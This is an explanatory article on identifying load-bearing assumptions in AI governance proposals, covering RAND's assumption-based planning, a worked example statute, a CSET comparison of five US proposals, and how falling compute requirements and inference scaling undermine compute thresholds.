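# Identifying the load-bearing assumptions behind AI governance strategies

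## What is a load-bearing assumption, and which AI governance strategies rest on them?

AI governance is the set of laws, norms, institutions and company practices that affect how people develop, release and use artificial intelligence. Every proposal in the field depends on assumptions about the technology, the companies that build it or the governments that would enforce the rules. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly should it prove false. For example, a law that covers only AI systems trained in very large data centres depends on the assumption that dangerous systems will be trained there. If a small group could train one on modest equipment, the law would not cover it, and legislators would need another way to decide whom to regulate.

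The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from assumption-based planning, a method that the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, developed for the US Army around 1990. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses a similar concept, "strategic parameters", for features of the world that largely determine which policies can work, such as the future course of AI development. It traces disputes between rival approaches to different views of those features. In November 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared governance proposals by their underlying assumptions, including those that several proposals share.

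### Assumption-based planning

RAND's researchers were helping the Army think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The usual approach was to extrapolate current trends into one most likely future and plan for that. This was reasonable during the Cold War, in the view of Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, but after the Soviet collapse no single future was very likely, and a plan made for one of them could be badly wrong. They proposed starting from something that planners can know today, namely what the existing plan already assumes. The method therefore tests and repairs plans more than it creates them. It has five steps:

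1. Find the assumptions in the plan, unstated ones included.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Set signposts, which are observable events or measurements showing that an assumption is weakening or has failed.
4. Choose shaping actions, which are things to do now to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, or hedges, which are things to do now so that the plan's aim survives if the assumption fails.

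The second step is to check, for each assumption, whether the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false, and whether a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. An assumption is vulnerable if such an event could make it false.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* explains these terms using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes that the guest is free on Friday, which is load-bearing because there is no dinner without the guest. This assumption is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but probably safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. The plan also assumes fine weather, and the morning forecast is a signpost for that. If the car has been giving trouble, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and asking the neighbour today about borrowing theirs is a hedge.

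"Load-bearing" is narrower than "important", the word RAND first used. Dewar and colleagues examined Army documents that assumed American forces would fight alongside those of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this, but the assumption was not load-bearing, because the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight alone. The documents also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if the weapons proved ineffective.

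The test of vulnerability needs a time limit, because almost any assumption can fail given long enough. The same belief about computer chips might be safe for a two-year rule and doubtful for a ten-year treaty. The test also covers failures that could happen even if planners don't expect them. Dewar and colleagues point out that a planner trimming a long list would once have removed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as too unlikely.

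A good signpost is unambiguous and difficult to fake, and many fall short. For example, the Army considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and Dewar and colleagues doubted that even seven UN interventions in a row would settle whether this had happened. Planners can wait for a signpost if it would appear early enough for them to respond, but otherwise they have to act before it appears. Legislation often takes years to pass and come into force, so having to act before the signpost appears is probably common in AI policy.

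The evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method is worthwhile, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's later case for it consists largely of anecdotes from his own consulting. This evidence is enough to justify the method as a disciplined way to question a plan, and Dewar and colleagues do not claim that it can predict the future.

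### The AI terms that the plans use

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer adjusts these numbers by processing huge quantities of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, so developers spread the work across many thousands of chips.

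A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find methods that reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

Running a trained model, known as inference, uses compute every time someone asks the model to do something. Developers have found that they can get better results through inference scaling, which means spending more compute at this stage, for example by letting the model work through intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment produced with guidance from over 100 experts, credits inference scaling with particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. A rule that counts only training compute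 leaves out the compute used for inference.

That gap is one reason Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, question what they call model-level governance. They say it assumes that what a model can do depends mainly on the compute and data used to train it. They argue that this is becoming less true as users add inference compute, connect models to software tools or supply them with restricted data. They would keep model-level rules and add rules for the companies, cloud services and AI agents around the model.

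A frontier developer is a company or body that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Goemans and colleagues note that this training is so expensive that typically only a small number of companies do it. Some developers keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models through a service that the developer can monitor or shut off. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot withdraw the copies or watch what people do with them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

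Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. Testers might check whether it can find and exploit software flaws, or help a novice with a biological weapon. They have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a weak result may only mean that they prompted it badly.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release, including to help build the next model. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a commentator who is generally wary of new regulation, finds it practical in principle to require evaluations before a company uses a model to help build the next one, though he asks who would set the criteria. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Representative Lori Trahan was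 reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit duties where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Seven strategies and what they take for granted

Compute rules regulate AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Some set a compute threshold, while others are know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a supplier, here usually a company that rents out computing power, to check who its customers are and, in some versions, what they do with the service. Both kinds assume that dangerous systems need a lot of compute and that regulators can find out who is using it.

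Export controls also act on chips, but they target a rival country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the United States already restricts exports of certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau and a group of other countries. Those companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to provide them with "significant" computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The strategy assumes that denying chips to a rival gives the country imposing the controls a lead, and that the lead lasts long enough to be worth having.

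Pre-release testing strategies require developers to evaluate a model before release, sometimes as a condition of releasing it. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make these evaluations compulsory, but none had become law as of Tam's November 2026 survey, *United States*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would require testing but give the government little power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. All versions of the strategy assume that tests will reveal a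 danger if it exists, and most assume that release is the right time to look for it.

Several US states have written laws aimed at a few large developers. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Those companies must publish safety frameworks describing how they manage serious risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. This approach spares small firms the paperwork and gives the regulator a short list of companies to watch, but it works only as long as the models that pose serious risks come from companies on that list.

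Step-by-step regulation starts with light duties and tightens them as evidence comes in, which assumes that regulators can learn faster than the danger grows. It responds to what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Duties that generate information are a natural first step. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws can therefore serve both this strategy and the one aimed at large developers.

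Liability leaves more of the decision to companies. The law makes a developer or user pay for harm their AI system causes, and the prospect of paying is meant to make them careful in advance. In a November 2026 roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, Lau and colleagues mention liability rules alongside mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Liability can deter only if a court can trace the harm to a defendant and the defendant can pay.

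Under international agreements, states would accept common limits or duties, so that none loses by being careful alone. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that there is interest in Brussels in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections. Such an agreement assumes that each state can check whether the others comply, and that governments control the activity they make promises about.

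All seven strategies depend on governments continuing to want to act. Some also share narrower dependencies. For example, compute rules and export controls both depend on advanced AI requiring large numbers of advanced chips. Safeguards that depend on the same thing can all fail at once, which is called common-cause failure. A government that adopts four policies may therefore have fewer than four independent protections.

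### Assumptions that nobody watches

Acknowledged uncertainty can delay or weaken a policy, but people who know they are unsure tend to commission research, put a review date in the law or prepare a fallback. A false assumption prompts none of these precautions, because nobody responsible for the plan doubts it.

Dewar reports that in late 2000 his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The planning head was taken aback but agreed it would be prudent to think through a downturn or two. The market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar also describes how success can hide an assumption that planners once stated openly. The organisation turns it into standard procedure and forgets why the procedure exists. Eventually nobody inside can challenge it because everyone accepts it.

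Assumptions are especially likely to go unexamined in law, because they can become part of a definition that officials apply with no particular reason to ask whether the belief behind it still holds. Sometimes the definition also keeps officials from receiving evidence that the belief is false. The RAISE Act, for example, requires only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If serious danger began to come from a smaller developer, that developer would have no duty under the Act to report the first signs.

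## How do you find the assumptions in an AI governance proposal?

The simplest way to find a proposal's assumptions is to take it sentence by sentence and ask what has to be true for each one to work. The following statute is invented, but its parts resemble those of real frontier AI bills:

1. A developer that trains an AI model using more than 10^26 FLOP must register with the AI Agency.
2. The developer must test the model for the dangers listed in Schedule 1 before releasing it.
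3. The developer must report the test results to the Agency.
4. The Agency may block the release of a model that it considers too dangerous.

Suppose the aim is to prevent large-scale loss of life, and legislators expect the statute to last five years. Each sentence of the proposal leads to several statements of the form "this works only if...". The table marks each statement as load-bearing, vulnerable within those five years, both, or neither.

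| Sentence | This works only if... | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register | dangerous models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train | Both | A dangerous model below the threshold would escape every duty, and training methods keep improving. |
| 1. Register | the Agency can find developers that do not register | Both | Registration would otherwise be voluntary in practice, and a developer could hide behind other companies. |
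| 1. Register | developers can calculate their training compute precisely | Vulnerable | Training may become harder to measure, but an error of a few per cent would affect few models. |
| 2. Test | Schedule 1 lists the dangers that matter | Both | A new model could cause a kind of harm that nobody listed. |
| 2. Test | the tests reveal a listed danger if it exists | Both | A weak test gives false reassurance, and new models may outgrow today's tests. |
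| 2. Test | serious harm comes only after release | Both | A developer could cause harm by using a model internally. |
| 2. Test | developers can afford the tests | Neither | A company that can pay for such a large training run can pay for testing. One that could not would have to keep its model unreleased. |
| 3. Report | developers report their results accurately | Both | Commercial pressure gives them a reason to leave out bad results. |
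| 3. Report | Agency staff can interpret the results | Both | The Agency could lose its specialists to better-paid jobs. |
| 4. Block | the Agency is willing to block a valuable model | Both | A new government could appoint a more lenient director. |
| 4. Block | courts continue to enforce lawful orders | Load-bearing | The power to block would be empty without them, but a general breakdown is unlikely in five years. |
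| 4. Block | a blocked model stays with its developer | Both | A thief or an employee could copy the weights. |

These markings are judgements, and someone who expected training methods to stop improving would change the first one. The table also leaves out assumptions that almost any law makes, for example that the country will still have a government. Dewar notes that a significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of which are either not load-bearing or not vulnerable.

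An assumption can be false without doing much damage. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions A Fatal Oversight* gives an example from Iraq, where planners wrongly assumed that a force of Iraqi expatriates would help provide security. This hardly mattered, because the force had fewer than 1,000 members. The planners also assumed that Iraqi officials and police would stay in their jobs, which was far more dangerous because the coalition would have to fill hundreds of thousands of posts if they left.

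### How CSET derived assumptions from five proposals

A fixed set of questions helps readers catch things they might miss when reading a proposal line by line. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a CSET report by Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), applies four questions to each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how to govern. "Why" is the objective, such as preventing catastrophes, and "what" is the area the proposal regulates, such as testing procedures. "Who" means the people or bodies that act, and "how" means the tools they use, such as audits or licences.

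They applied these questions to five American proposals:

- *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (October 2023), which is mostly about the company's internal practices.
- *Zero Trust AI Governance* (August 2023), by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups, which concentrates on consumer protection and competition.
- *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by 24 researchers that proposes safety standards and ways to enforce them.
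- SB-1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.
- *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (April 2024), by four US senators.

The researchers looked for assumptions in the links between the four answers. The "why" shows which risks a proposal treats as important and who is expected to have primary oversight. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether the proposal needs people with particular abilities. Comparing "why", "what" and "how" shows what must be true for the tools to achieve the objective. SB-1047, for example, required operators of computing clusters ("who") to assess whether customers were training a model covered by the bill, and to cut off their access if necessary ("how"). The bill therefore assumed that operators could do both.

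Narayanan and colleagues treated an assumption as shared if at least two proposals made it. The most common ones concern information, procedures and capable people:

| Assumption | Proposals out of five |
|---|---|
| Company disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Safety and risk management frameworks or standards are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
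| Government has enough skilled staff for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 |
| Third-party auditors exist and have the capacity and access to audit AI systems | 4 |
| Developers can put high-level guidance into practice | 4 |
| Identifying and tracking risks before they become harms is effective | 4 |
| Mechanisms to ensure compliance are necessary | 4 |
| Mechanisms to monitor AI's impacts are necessary | 4 |
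| Incident reporting frameworks are necessary | 3 |
| Preventing the theft or leakage of models is effective | 3 |

The proposals agree less on other techniques. Watermarking AI output, tracing harms to an AI system and monitoring customers' use of compute each appear in only two or three proposals. A few assumptions appear in only one proposal. Only OpenAI's proposal assumes that risks are best managed at deployment, and only SB-1047 assumes that developers can shut a model down completely.

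The proposals agree less on disclosure than the count suggests. OpenAI's proposal did not specifically mention giving information to the government. Narayanan and colleagues counted it because OpenAI proposed a way to tell other AI laboratories about weaknesses in released models, and suggested publishing system cards, which are documents explaining how a system works. A regulator that needed confidential test results could not assume from this that it had OpenAI's support.

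The counts also show how common an assumption is, but not how much each proposal depends on it. Four proposals need outside auditors, but a shortage would do the most damage where auditors are the main check on developers. Narayanan and colleagues warn that governments could overburden auditors by adopting several proposals at once. There might be enough auditors for one of the four proposals but too few for all of them.

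Some of the study's assumptions are value judgements. Four proposals give government most of the responsibility for overseeing frontier AI, which reflects a view about who ought to have it. No event could prove that view false, so it cannot have a signpost. It is better to list such judgements separately from claims about what regulators or developers can do.

The study leaves out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. Applied to the invented statute, its method would therefore miss the assumption that the Agency can read a report and decide before the developer releases the model. The five proposals are all American and date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers drafted the study before California passed SB 53, its frontier AI law. The researchers do not judge the proposals' merits or systematically test whether the assumptions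 are true, though they mention reasons for doubt, including auditors who lack independence and incident reporting frameworks that few organisations have adopted.

### Finding unstated assumptions

Unstated assumptions probably deserve the most attention. RAND researchers studying the Army's doctrine read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of which the documents did not state. Dewar and colleagues published a sample from the list and concluded that only the unstated assumptions in the sample were arguably load-bearing.

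Dewar recommends looking for assumptions near the words "will" and "must", according to Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), a blog summary of his 2002 book. "Will" often introduces a prediction, as when a minister says that the most dangerous models will come from the largest companies. "Must", which the invented statute uses three times, often introduces a duty. A duty works only if someone can carry it out and someone else can notice if they don't.

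The summary also describes looking for a missing "therefore". A fully explained plan has the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that", but most plans give only the second half. For example, the statute requires developers to test before release without explaining why then. The full version might be "serious harm comes only after release, therefore developers must test before it", which makes the assumption easy to see. Dewar's book uses "rationalizing" a plan to mean connecting its actions to assumptions about the future.

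Dewar and colleagues found that statements of choice reveal more about a plan's assumptions than statements of quality. An army that decides to stress offensive operations over defence presumably does so because of something it expects about future wars. Promising the highest-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army would aim for the worst. A promise of "trustworthy AI" is similarly uninformative, but choosing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP over 10^25 reflects a belief about which models are dangerous.

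*Assumption Surfacing*, from the University of Udine, describes another technique. The analyst writes a counter-assumption beside each assumption and deletes any pair where it would make little difference which was true. In the invented statute, the opposite of "developers can calculate their training compute precisely" is "developers can only estimate it". The statute would work much the same either way, so the analyst can delete the pair. The analyst then rates the remaining assumptions by their potential impact.

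A plan can also create new assumptions. Dewar describes a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by modernising its own factories in a novel way. The company then depends on new equipment arriving on time, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years. The invented statute's threshold likewise gives developers a reason to train models just below 10^26 FLOP. The table therefore needs another row for the assumption that few developers will do this or that the resulting models will be safe.

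Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends asking whose interests an assumption serves. For example, the assumption that only very large training runs are dangerous benefits smaller developers, since the statute doesn't cover them. That benefit is a reason to check the assumption more carefully, but not evidence that it is false.

To find out which assumptions were vulnerable, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to guess the Army's role after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Dewar and colleagues wanted to stop the experts from simply extrapolating from current events. In the second round, the experts read everyone's questions and wrote ten more. In the third, which 14 of them completed, they ranked their questions and explained how each related to the Army's doctrine. For the invented statute, someone who had slept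 through its five years might ask whether anyone had built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, or whether the Agency had ever blocked a release.

### Choosing signposts and hedges

Each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable needs a signpost. A good signpost is observable, appears early enough to act on, is specific to one assumption and has someone assigned to watch for it. For the statute's threshold, a national laboratory finding one of the dangers in Schedule 1 in a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would be a better signpost than "growing concern about small models", which is too vague. The Agency would have to arrange the tests of these smaller models itself.

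The energy company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the offshore Troll field. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high, but better Soviet relations with the West could bring cheap Soviet gas into Europe. Shell's planners identified politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev brought one of those economists to Moscow as his chief adviser. Dewar and colleagues, who take the story from a book by Peter Schwartz, allow a signpost to concern more than one assumption. For example, signs of a Soviet collapse would also have mattered for nuclear deterrence and NATO. However, planners have to know in advance which assumptions a signpost concerns, or they will not know what to change when it appears.

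The best person to watch for a signpost may work for another organisation. Dewar and colleagues point out that intelligence staff are often better placed than the Army's doctrine writers to follow foreign weapons technology. Similarly, the AI Agency might need a cloud company to report unusual compute purchases, because the agency could not see them itself.

Dewar and colleagues judge whether a signpost is early enough by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how well planners could foresee the failure and how long a response would take. Planners don't need a warning if they could respond quickly enough after the failure. Suppose dangerous small models become widely available 12 months after a laboratory first finds one, and amending the statute takes 18 months. Legislators who started on the day of the discovery would be six months late, so they would need to put a hedge in the original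 statute.

A good hedge helps if the assumption fails and does little harm if it holds. The statute could include a fifth sentence allowing the Agency to regulate a smaller model if tests found a listed danger in it. If no such model appeared, this power would do little harm, although it would leave small developers less certain about their duties. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would also cover more small models, but it would be a worse hedge because many more developers would have to register and test even if the assumption held.

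Shell hedged by cutting the cost of the Troll project and declining to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. This is only one success, and Dewar and colleagues don't say how many hedges Shell paid for and never needed.

A hedge can also make an assumption more likely to fail. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing still and looking fierce may prevent an attack, but backing away to get a head start may provoke one. If the AI Agency published a plan for regulating without developers' cooperation, some developers might see less reason to cooperate.

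### Objections to the method

One objection is that the list never ends. Dewar and colleagues admit they have no rule for the right number of assumptions, but they say "2,000 is clearly too many". They advise planners to keep doubtful entries until they have checked which are vulnerable. If the list is still too long, planners can rank the entries by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing within the plan's period. Leaders should approve any cuts, because removing an assumption also removes the options for dealing with it.

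The number of assumptions is a poor measure of a plan's weakness because it depends on how finely the analyst divides them. If ten assumptions each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be about 35%. If the analyst split each one in two and gave every half a 90% chance, the result would be about 12% for the same plan. It is therefore more useful to ask which failures would matter most than to multiply the probabilities.

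Dewar and colleagues are not very worried about missing an assumption, because planners can add it when they repeat the exercise. This is less reassuring for a statute, which may stay unchanged for years. Iley and Bil's 2015 paper on engineering support services, *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, criticises assumption-based planning for having no regular review step. Legislators can add one by putting a review date in the law. Iley and Bil's complaint that the method has no explicit step for finding the causes of failure is less convincing, because planners using RAND's 1993 account should record the different ways in which an assumption could fail. The account lists five for the assumption that the Army would keep large forces in Europe, including a European request to leave and pressure from the American public to withdraw.

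A harder problem is that analysts tend to find the assumptions they already doubt. Someone who distrusts AI companies will quickly ask whether developers report honestly, but may never ask whether the Agency can understand the reports. Mason (1969), in *A dialectical approach to strategic planning*, argued that a good planning technique should suggest new and more relevant assumptions as well as expose existing ones. Dewar's remedy is to show outsiders the list and tell them "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which encourages them to add to it. He reports that planners have found some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

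This helps only if the outsiders think differently from the people who wrote the list. All the experts in RAND's exercise worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers. For the invented statute, it would be better to ask an engineer at a small AI company and an official who would have to sign an order blocking a release.

Critics may also object that a proposal's silence on a point is not an assumption. Narayanan and colleagues take silence to mean only that the proposal does not explicitly address the point. For example, the civil society and academic proposals do not discuss whether developers can prevent model theft. The writers may have thought the problem unimportant, or important but unlikely to be solved for a long time.

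This rule makes sense for describing what a proposal's authors believe, but a plan can depend on something they never considered. The invented statute mentions neither the security of model weights nor watermarking. It depends on security, because blocking a release achieves little if a thief then publishes the weights, but not on watermarking, because every part of it would work the same without watermarks. The CSET counts may therefore understate how many proposals depend on preventing theft. The academic proposal, for instance, includes licences for deploying some models, but someone who stole a model would probably deploy it without one.

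Anyone who claims that a plan has an unstated assumption should be able to show where the plan relies on it. To show that the Army assumed its long-range weapons would be effective, Dewar and colleagues would point to the passages that relied on those weapons and note that the documents did not discuss what to do if the weapons failed.

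## Will dangerous AI keep needing large amounts of compute?

Compute-based rules depend on dangerous AI systems still needing a lot of compute, but the amount needed to reach any given capability falls every year.

### The case for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but these are harder to control. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and a chip running one developer's work cannot run another's at the same time.

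Sastry and colleagues describe four properties that make compute convenient to regulate. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, few firms make the most advanced chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for advanced chips, and it relied on lithography machines that only ASML produces.

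All four properties would remain even if a dangerous model needed very few chips. The case for a compute threshold depends on the further assumption that more training compute makes models more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous.

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, support the link between compute and capability. They predict quite well how a language model's next-word errors shrink as compute grows, but Sastry and colleagues warn that they predict specific skills less reliably.

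The link between capability and danger is looser. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the language model GPT-3. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would also cover a huge number of harmless models, so Sastry and colleagues leave specialised models to other policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It recommends using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not whether a developer may go ahead.

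### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and better methods divide the compute needed for it by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs 10^26 / g^t FLOP. The table shows the result after two years for four values of g from published estimates. The last column shows how long the training run would take on 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second without interruption. The original run would take those chips more than three years.

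| Yearly factor g | Time for the requirement to halve | Compute needed after two years | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 month |
| 16 | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.5 days |
| 60 | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 hours |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss the new models that need less compute in every row. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would still barely cover the capability after two years if g were 3, but would stop covering it after about seven months if g were 60.

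Chips also become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Even at g = 3, the cost of reproducing the capability would therefore fall about 18-fold over two years.

### Why estimates of g differ

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from two standard collections. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study covers only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

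The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a capability index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score on the index, it measures how quickly the smallest training run that could reach that score shrank. The models benefited from post-training, which is further training after the initial stage, for example to reason through problems. Some may also have benefited from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output.

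*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median rate across scores of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. One reason to prefer the median is that the rates range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, and dropping the score with the highest rate would cut the weighted average to about 25×. The researcher expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

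Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, compares these and other estimates. It includes a 2025 follow-up by Ho and others, whose main result was 6×, with alternative methods giving 10× and 20×. The article's best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though its author admits that the number might change from day to day. One problem is that companies often keep their training compute secret. Another is that much of the progress may come from better data, including data generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities while using about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute spent on the original.

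The benefit of a new method may also depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without important inventions from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' method implies that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold over that period, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. They also compared LSTMs, an older design, with transformers, the design behind most current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

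If that pattern continues at larger scales, most past gains went to developers who already had a lot of compute. Epoch AI's article presents this tentatively, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. The finding is also of limited reassurance for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer with 10^24 FLOP has far more compute than any of these experiments used and could probably use most of the new methods too.

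The rate that matters for a threshold is the catch-up rate, which is how quickly others can reproduce a capability with less compute than the developer that reached it first. It doesn't matter to a regulator whether they use a better algorithm, better data or distillation, so Ho and colleagues' 3× is probably too low as a catch-up rate. MIRI's figures may be too high, because later developers may have tuned their models to do well on the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. All these estimates measure general performance, and the catch-up rate for a specific dangerous capability could be higher or lower.

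The evidence doesn't justify choosing a single value of g, but a fixed threshold looks weak at any of the estimated values. The hypothetical statute, with its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, was meant to last five years. Even at g = 3, a developer could by the end of that period use about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to reproduce a capability that originally took 10^26.

### Inference scaling

Training compute can also stop tracking danger without any improvement in training methods. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a user could make a model below a threshold perform like one above it by spending more compute on inference. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. His rule of thumb counts powers of ten:

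effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference

For example, suppose a user multiplies the inference compute of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP by 10,000 (10^4). The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, although the law would still treat it as a 10^24 FLOP model. The research behind the rule supports a wide range of estimates, from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

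Extra inference would be expensive across millions of conversations, but someone with a harmful purpose may need it for only a few important tasks. Ord notes that it helps most on long tasks and on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as some programming. Software exploits may fit that description, since an attacker can test whether one works. Extra inference is probably less useful for tasks that depend on laboratory experiments.

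The main limit Ord found was that many techniques stop improving results after a certain amount of inference. A user who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But developers were already raising this limit, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Ord wrote after reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains, and he considered a future in which training compute stayed near GPT-4's level. The largest training runs have since grown well beyond that. His objection to thresholds still holds, because it assumes only that users can make up for less training with more inference. He also says thresholds would work better if developers used the extra inference to produce training data for the next model, because large training runs could then become more important again.

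*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the assumptions about inference behind three policy instruments: the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order with its 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold, and Britain's emerging, non-statutory approach to frontier AI. None attaches an obligation to inference compute. The sample is small but includes the best-known thresholds. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but cannot govern what happens after training, including the addition of software tools.

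### Why new dangers may still appear first at the largest developers

Better methods help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where a given level of performance costs less over time, from a performance effect, where a fixed budget buys more performance over time. In their model, performance depends on spending, p = f(i), and f rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. If everyone has access to the same improvements, the developer that spends the most stays ahead.

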